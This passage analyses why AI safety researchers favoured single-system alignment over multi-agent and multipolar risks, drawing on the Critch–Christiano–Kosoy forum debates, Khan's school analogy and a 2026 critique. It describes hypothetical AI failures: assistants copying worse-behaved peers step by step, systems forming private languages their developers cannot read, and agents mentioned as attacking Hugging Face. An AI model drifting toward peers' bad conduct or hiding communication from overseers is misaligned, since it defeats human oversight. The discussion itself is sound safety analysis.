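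A later study shows how strongly available data can shape that step. In early 2026, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, including Douglas and Duvenaud, searched people's conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the model was distorting users' beliefs or making their decisions for them. This was technical work on disempowerment with plenty of real evidence, but each conversation involved one person and one AI system. An AI company has millions of such records, but no comparable record of how a market or a government changes when everybody in it has an assistant.

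## The reasons researchers gave

According to the priority explanation, researchers knew about multi/multi problems but chose to solve the single/single case first. Several of them discussed this choice publicly in November 2020, before most of the gap had opened, so their reasons were not excuses made after the fact.

A reader could have concluded from ARCHES that alignment should come first, because Critch and Krueger call it the first and simplest prerequisite for safely bringing highly capable AI into society. But they also warn about releasing single/single results too early, advise an early start on multi/multi problems as a precaution, and say they are not arguing for any particular priority among their 29 directions.

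### The debate under Critch's post

Five months later, Critch went further in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), which he wrote alone. He argued that progress on alignment speeds up the release of powerful systems, leaving society less time to agree on treaties about their use. He also described something very like the priority explanation. In 2011, a presentation by the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng had convinced him that deep learning would take off and that alignment work would become necessary. AI researchers at the time said it was "too soon to think about" alignment. By 2020, Critch thought many alignment researchers had the same attitude to what had to come after alignment.

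Fourteen other people commented on the post. These were their main arguments, with the answers they got:

1. Alignment reduces the risk directly. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued that if developers can better control what their systems try to do, fewer systems will try to do things that nobody wants. He couldn't tell which step Critch rejected. Critch might think that developers would gain this control anyway, that they would not deploy anything until they had it, or that other risks were larger. In a reply the following spring, Critch chose the last of these. He put the largest share of his probability of existential failure on problems other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators.

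2. Existing institutions can put aligned AI to use. Christiano expected companies and governments to use the same alignment methods as individuals, and AI systems that represent people to deal with each other in markets and democracies. He asked which of the remaining risks technical research could reduce. Improving institutions was, to him, one of the most important things anyone could do, but it would mostly not look like AI research, and he doubted that computer scientists were the best people for it. Critch answered that giving everyone a more capable assistant doesn't automatically make society healthier, and might hasten a destructive outcome. He wanted systems that "fit into" society, which means that outsiders can see what they are doing and whether it is fair.

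3. The right order depends on things nobody knows. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, separated "atomic" alignment, of one system with one user, from "social" alignment, of all AI systems with society. If atomic alignment fails, the future contains almost nothing that people value. If only social alignment fails, a small group may take all the power, or factions may go to war. Which to work on depends on how fast each would progress by default, how hard each is, whether one needs the other first, and how bad the second outcome would be for everyone outside the elite. She was "less convinced" than Critch that social alignment should come first, and asked for more detailed arguments.

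4. Single/single methods are components of the solution. A commenter called Nisan imagined an agent that helps two people to draw up a contract within a policy written by a third. Nobody can build it without first knowing how to build an agent that does what one person wants. Another commenter, William_S, expected that systems would have to learn what people consider fair, because no simple formula would capture it. Critch has no reply to either of them in the thread.

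5. The same methods would meet society's demands. Critch wanted researchers to prepare for demands that the public would later make of AI companies. Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, replied that most such demands would ask for AI systems with some loosely worded property, such as fairness. Engineers would decide which behaviours have the property, train the system to behave that way, and use robustness research to make sure that it still does in unfamiliar situations. He thought that this could, within a decade, produce chatbots that almost never trick people into thinking they are human.

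6. Regulators do not need new technology. Koen Holtman had worked for a company that made medical equipment, where the law required a record of every step in development. A regulator could inspect the record and keep the product off the market. Holtman saw no technical obstacle to applying the same rules to powerful AI, and therefore ranked interpretability, fairness and accountability research lower than Critch did.

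Shah's proposal works best when one system can have the required property by itself. An engineer can train Ana's assistant never to exceed a spending limit. Saving the forest is harder because no single assistant strips it, so somebody first has to work out what each assistant may take and how that should change when a new workshop opens.

Holtman's proposal has a similar weakness, since every company's records could be in order while the market as a whole goes wrong. Still, his example shows that much oversight could begin without any research. William_S suspected the same. He asked Critch for detailed examples of future demands that would be impossible to meet without new research, and got no reply in the thread.

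Sammy Martin, who was doing research on learning agents that vote, gave a better answer to Christiano's doubts about institutions. Martin thought it was too early to say that AI would need only the kinds of reform that institutions need anyway. Experiments might show that learning agents tend to coordinate in a particular harmful way that a specific regulation could prevent. Solving single/single alignment might also prevent it, but Martin saw no reason to rely only on "plan A" when "plan B" was relatively neglected. Christiano agreed that ruling this out would be premature, but asked why anyone would consider plan B much more important even before taking its neglect into account.

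He also pressed Kosoy on why a company or a government could not use atomic alignment methods to serve its shareholders or citizens. Her answer depended on how many powerful systems there would be. If there were only one, it would need a democratic design or very secure controls on access. If everyone had one, those with the most capital would buy the most power, and only regulation could keep everyone else from becoming irrelevant. With a moderate number, society could do without a method for aligning one system with many users, but the systems would have to be good at coordinating with each other. Very capable systems might acquire that ability automatically, but she didn't think anyone could count on it.

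### When companies release their products

Critch's claim that alignment progress speeds up deployment depends on how companies decide a product is ready. He and Christiano debated this point in relation to robustness research, but Critch had made the same objection to alignment research.

Critch assumed that a company releases a product once its reliability reaches a certain level. Christiano thought companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. Suppose an assistant scores 80 for reliability and 50 for speed, and both scores rise by 5 points a year. A research breakthrough then adds 10 points to reliability at once.

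| The company releases the assistant when | Without the breakthrough | With the breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| reliability reaches 95 | after 3 years, with reliability at 95 | after 1 year, with reliability at 95 |
| reliability and speed add up to 150 | after 2 years, with reliability at 90 | after 1 year, with reliability at 95 |

The breakthrough brings the release forward under both rules, but it makes the released product more reliable only under Christiano's. Critch replied that reliability matters so much more than anything else in these decisions that treating it as the only factor is roughly correct. Neither offered data on how companies had made such decisions, though a historian of technology could investigate this.

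Nisan did not accept Critch's claim, for a different reason: he doubted that an assistant good enough to pass a company's internal review and avoid immediate lawsuits would also be good enough not to cause a catastrophe. If customers are satisfied with a reliability of 95 and survival requires 99, companies will stop improving their assistants too soon, and researchers with other motives will have to supply the last four points. On this view, both single/single and multi/single alignment need deliberate effort, because the market may not provide either.

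Critch recommended that people who care about existential safety learn about robustness research, and he didn't want anyone to suppress or fear it. He denied only that further contributions to it would do much for humanity's long-term prospects.

### Aligned companies in a harmful competition

Critch hoped that *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* would change some minds. When it came out in spring 2021, he told Kosoy that most of his probability of human extinction from transformative AI came from the kind of failure it describes, and asked whether it convinced her.

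The post is about "robust agent-agnostic processes", which carry on in much the same way regardless of which agents perform which parts. Critch gives wars and economies as obvious examples. If Ana refuses to join a bidding war for timber, another workshop takes her place and the bidding continues. A message headed *AI alignment reading group* on an Oregon State University mailing list announced a Friday discussion of the idea.

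Kosoy thought the companies in the story ruined humanity because their AI systems were misaligned with their owners in the ordinary way, so the story did not show a need for a new kind of alignment research. Critch replied that he had not asked for one. He wanted people who worry about extinction to take up existing fields such as multi-agent reinforcement learning, social choice and fairness.

Christiano agreed with Kosoy about the story and asked for the missing steps. If an automated chief executive is aligned with its company's board, it should sit down with the board and explain that things are going badly. Critch's answer can be set out in four steps:

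1. The automated chief executive meets the board regularly, and the meetings keep its decisions close to what the board wants.
2. Other companies hold fewer meetings, act faster and win business.
3. The board tells its chief executive to stop checking in. It warns them that its decisions will suit them less well, and they tell it to go ahead anyway.
4. Every board wishes that the others would slow down, but they fail to reach an agreement, and competition law may stand in the way of one.

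At each step, the system does what its owners told it to do. Critch called the result a bargaining failure. He admitted he should have used the term more often in the post, because he had wrongly assumed readers would see it.

Christiano and Critch disagreed partly because they used the word "aligned" differently. Christiano wrote as though a system is either aligned or not, while Critch saw alignment as a matter of degree and thought it dangerous to treat nearly perfect alignment as perfect. If an AI assistant makes a million decisions for someone, and each has a 99.99% chance of being what that person wants, about 100 of them will go wrong.

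Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how much a company would lose by looking after people. Christiano thought that even over very long periods, a company would lose very little by preserving human values, so competition need not eliminate companies that do. Critch accepted this for the long run but not for the first years of rapid automation. Suppose two companies start at the same size and one grows by 10% a year. If consulting people slows the other's growth to 9.9%, the first will be only about 5% larger after 50 years. If it slows the other's growth to 5%, the first will be about ten times as large. Neither Christiano nor Critch had measurements to show which case is closer to reality.

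Kosoy then offered a reason to do the single/single work first even if Critch was right about bargaining. People with aligned AI systems could ask them to design more cooperative successors, and the systems would have an incentive to become cooperative if they thought others might do the same. She thought solving single/single alignment would plausibly solve cooperation too, but said the question needed much more research. Critch thought one more careful researcher would do more good by studying how AI-assisted companies and countries could reach agreements. He would change his mind if the largest technology companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies want.

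Shah wrote in his newsletter summary of the exchange that his best guess was that technical researchers would have more impact working on alignment, other things being equal. But he thought this mattered less for any given person than which subject they found more interesting. Critch agreed emphatically. He complained that almost everyone who worried about existential risk worked on alignment and almost nobody worked on cooperation or multi/multi problems.

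If Shah was right about interest, some of the neglect may have come from what researchers enjoyed rather than how they ranked the problems. A student who enjoys taking neural networks apart will study interpretability whether or not it should logically come first. Critch's 2021 post consists of scenarios, which gave such a student little to work with. One reader asked for a post about a single agent-agnostic process, with its cause and the empirical evidence that it exists, which would have been a starting point for an experiment.

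### A school for AI systems

Some researchers tried to persuade their colleagues by starting from single-agent safety. Akbir Khan's *Why multi-agent safety is important* addressed machine-learning researchers who worked on single-agent safety, and Khan revised his argument in response to criticism from Robert Kirk. He seems to have written it in 2022, since DALL-E 2 and Imagen were the current rival image generators at the time. He later co-wrote the 2025 report on multi-agent risks by Hammond and colleagues.

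Khan compares an AI system to a child on its first day at school. The child starts the day sharing its parents' values perfectly, and the parents check on it every evening. In this comparison, single-agent safety means keeping the child aligned in a class of one, and multi-agent safety means keeping it aligned in a class of 30. He assumes that AI systems will improve over months or years, that they will have to learn from the real world to do so, and that many competing companies will run them at the same time.

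Some familiar problems become harder when AI systems interact. Researchers who search for situations that make a system misbehave must also search through everything other systems might do. A system's reasoning is also harder to understand, because it may develop a private language with other systems, and its developer can inspect only one side of the conversation.

Other problems are new. Khan is particularly concerned that AI systems may imitate successful but badly behaved peers. Suppose that Ana's assistant copies any assistant that earns more, as long as their conduct differs by no more than one unit on some scale. A supplier's assistant earns more by behaving 0.9 units worse, so Ana's copies it. The supplier's assistant then gets another 0.9 units worse, and Ana's follows. After ten rounds, Ana's assistant behaves nine units worse than it did at the start, although each step was within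 the limit. This could happen without retraining, because what a language model reads can greatly change its behaviour.

Khan's argument gives a researcher who works on single agents a selfish reason to care about other people's systems, because they may corrupt or exploit her own. That makes it easier to accept than Critch's, but it also changes the problem. The parents in the analogy want to keep their own child aligned, and they have no disagreement with each other to resolve. A researcher could follow this advice and do excellent work on robustness among many agents without studying stakeholders who want different things.

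Khan also acknowledges that solutions were lacking. International agreements tend to come after the damage and give the parties a reason to cheat. Training every system to be altruistic would require the consent of all their owners. Opponent shaping trains an agent to act so that others learn to cooperate, but at the time it worked only if the agent knew the others' internal settings or how they learned. Someone convinced by Khan that the problem was serious could still have reasonably decided to wait for better tools.

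### The charge of a "monolith fixation"

In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a critic on a safety forum accused safety researchers of a "monolith fixation", a habit of thinking about one powerful AI and treating multi-agent problems as less important. The critic traced this habit to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who theorised in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a world with several superintelligent systems would be unstable. If such a world can only be a brief stage on the way to a single dominant system, there is little reason to study it.

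Some of the record fits this explanation. Most of the technical agendas that Critch and Krueger reviewed, which date from 2014 onwards, left out the case of several stakeholders. Raemon, a LessWrong user, wrote in a later review that Critch's post differed sharply from a way of thinking common on the site, especially around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Raemon's rough guess was that people who thought this way expected the first developer of AGI to gain an overwhelming advantage and regarded dealing with existing institutions as largely a waste of time. Another commenter, Ofer, supposed that Critch would think better of single/single research if he came to expect a sudden jump in AI capabilities.

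However, the charge of being fixated on a monolith doesn't fit the people who argued most with Critch. Christiano expected companies, governments and individuals all to have AI systems that trade and negotiate. Kosoy treated a single dominant system as one of three possibilities. In a separate discussion, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought a world full of superintelligent systems was the default expectation, but that this made little difference to the importance of alignment. These people expected or allowed for many AI systems and still preferred to work on aligning one at a time, though they may have been wrong about what would help.

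Bostrom's book is also a doubtful explanation, since it has a chapter on multipolar scenarios. The subject did get attention on the forums in 2020. LessWrong's moderators selected Critch's post for special promotion, and it later appeared among the site's best posts of the year. The critic who complained that multi-agent work rarely reaches the front page was describing 2026 and gave no count.

The critic also argued that commentators on the Hugging Face attack had gone back to worrying about a takeover by a single model. One analysis the critic cites as an example has "AI swarms" in its title, and the critic concedes that it treats the incident as a multi-agent failure. The complaint may still be fair in a narrower sense, because a commentator can describe a swarm accurately and then consider only whether it might seize power as if it were a single agent. That leaves out harm that no system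 intends, which was Critch's main concern.

### Doubts about the danger and doubts about the remedy

Some of the people who disagreed with Critch in the 2020 and 2021 debates thought that interactions among many parties were less dangerous than he believed. Others accepted much of the danger but doubted that technical research on it was the best response.

| Researcher | View of the danger once single systems are aligned | View of what would reduce it |
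|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Many important problems would remain, but the 2021 story did not show how aligned companies would cause extinction | Better institutions, mostly without AI research, and AI that is good at tasks useful for guiding society |
| Kosoy | Extreme inequality or war between factions is possible | Uncertain; aligned AI might solve cooperation itself |
| Shah | Society's default responses will probably do much better than Critch expected | Mainly the research on specification and robustness that already existed |
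| Holtman | Companies need strong oversight | Records and audits of the kind that medical equipment already requires |
| Martin | AI systems might coordinate in unexpected, damaging ways | Experiments that combine learning agents with social choice |

Shah came closest to doubting the danger itself. He had earlier estimated about a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from misaligned systems if nobody made a special effort to prevent it, reasoning that companies already had strong incentives to avoid it. He suspected that he and Critch might agree about those incentives and differ mainly over governance, where he was "a lot more optimistic".

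Doubts about the remedy were more common. Christiano's are especially hard to reconcile with the simple form of the priority explanation, because he ranked better institutions among the most important things to work on. He thought other people were better suited to that work, which is closer to the discipline explanation, and did not say that researchers should turn to it after finishing alignment. Researchers who were only waiting for alignment to improve can be expected to move to multi/multi problems as it does, while those who consider these problems a job for other professions can be expected to stay where they are.

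The argument that single/single work has to come first appears in Nisan's comment and Kosoy's list of unknowns. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, made the related point that alignment looks necessary but not sufficient for existential safety. But research can start before its prerequisites are complete. In 2017, Critch and Russell worked out how a robot should serve two people with different beliefs, long before anyone could build a robot that reliably served one person.

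Filan also questioned the value of meeting society's demands. Established companies sometimes capture their regulators and use the rules to keep competitors out, so a technical method that makes a bad rule easier to enforce may do harm. He wanted researchers to help with legitimate demands but stop assuming that demands for accountability are usually legitimate. Critch agreed with that conclusion but still valued Europe's data-protection law because it had started a process through which the public could influence what companies' systems are allowed to do.

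### How far to trust the stated reasons

Researchers can give reasons to justify work they were going to do anyway. Christiano was the first author of a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, a field that Critch had just scored 1 out of 10 for helpfulness, and Shah had also published in it. Both had put years of effort into the work they were defending, and their reputations were tied to it. The same applies to Critch, who had published on serving several people at once and gave social choice a high score. Their arguments may still be right, but the fact that someone made an argument in a comment is weak evidence that it determined what they worked on.

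Some researchers may have chosen their topic without weighing it against others. One commenter, Adam Shimi, mentioned that a friend had recently asked what to study for a doctorate to help with existential safety. Shimi had suggested interpretability, and was glad to have Critch's post to recommend in future. If many students got informal advice like that, the field could have filled up with single/single researchers.

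Published papers may be no better a guide to researchers' motives. Critch and Krueger noted that most work relevant to existential safety also applies to smaller problems, and that researchers tend to cite the smaller problems as their reason for doing it because these are more concrete. For example, an engineer worried about human extinction may introduce a paper by discussing traffic jams.

The debate also involved few people. Fifteen, including Critch, wrote the 34 comments on his 2020 post, and he, Christiano and Kosoy wrote 15 of them. The highest-scoring comments were Christiano's two main challenges and Filan's criticism of governance demands, which suggests that many readers valued the objections. But people vote for clear and interesting comments as well as ones they agree with, and these readers had all chosen to visit an alignment forum.

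Critch and Krueger report that Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed the 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 NeurIPS conference. They asked in 2016 about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 5% probability to an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising the risks of AI, and 12% wanted it to give less.

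So machine-learning researchers in general were not hostile to safety research four years before ARCHES. But the survey question covered all safety research together. A respondent who wanted more work on reliable self-driving cars and one who feared a war between rival AI systems would both have asked for a higher priority. The 2026 survey of 272 experts had a separate category for multi-agent risks, but its respondents had already seen AI agents become common, so their views are a poor guide to what researchers believed in 2021.

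Even a well-timed survey could mislead if its questions covered only the size of the risk. Suppose a researcher believes that 60% of the existential risk from AI comes from interactions among many parties and 40% from misaligned single systems, and that a year of her work would remove either one part in 10,000 of the first risk or one part in 1,000 of the second. A year on interactions would then remove 0.006% of the total risk, and a year on alignment 0.04%, nearly seven times as much. She would name interactions as the larger danger but choose to work on alignment. To explain her choice, the survey would need separate questions about how much technical work could achieve and whether she had the skills to do it.
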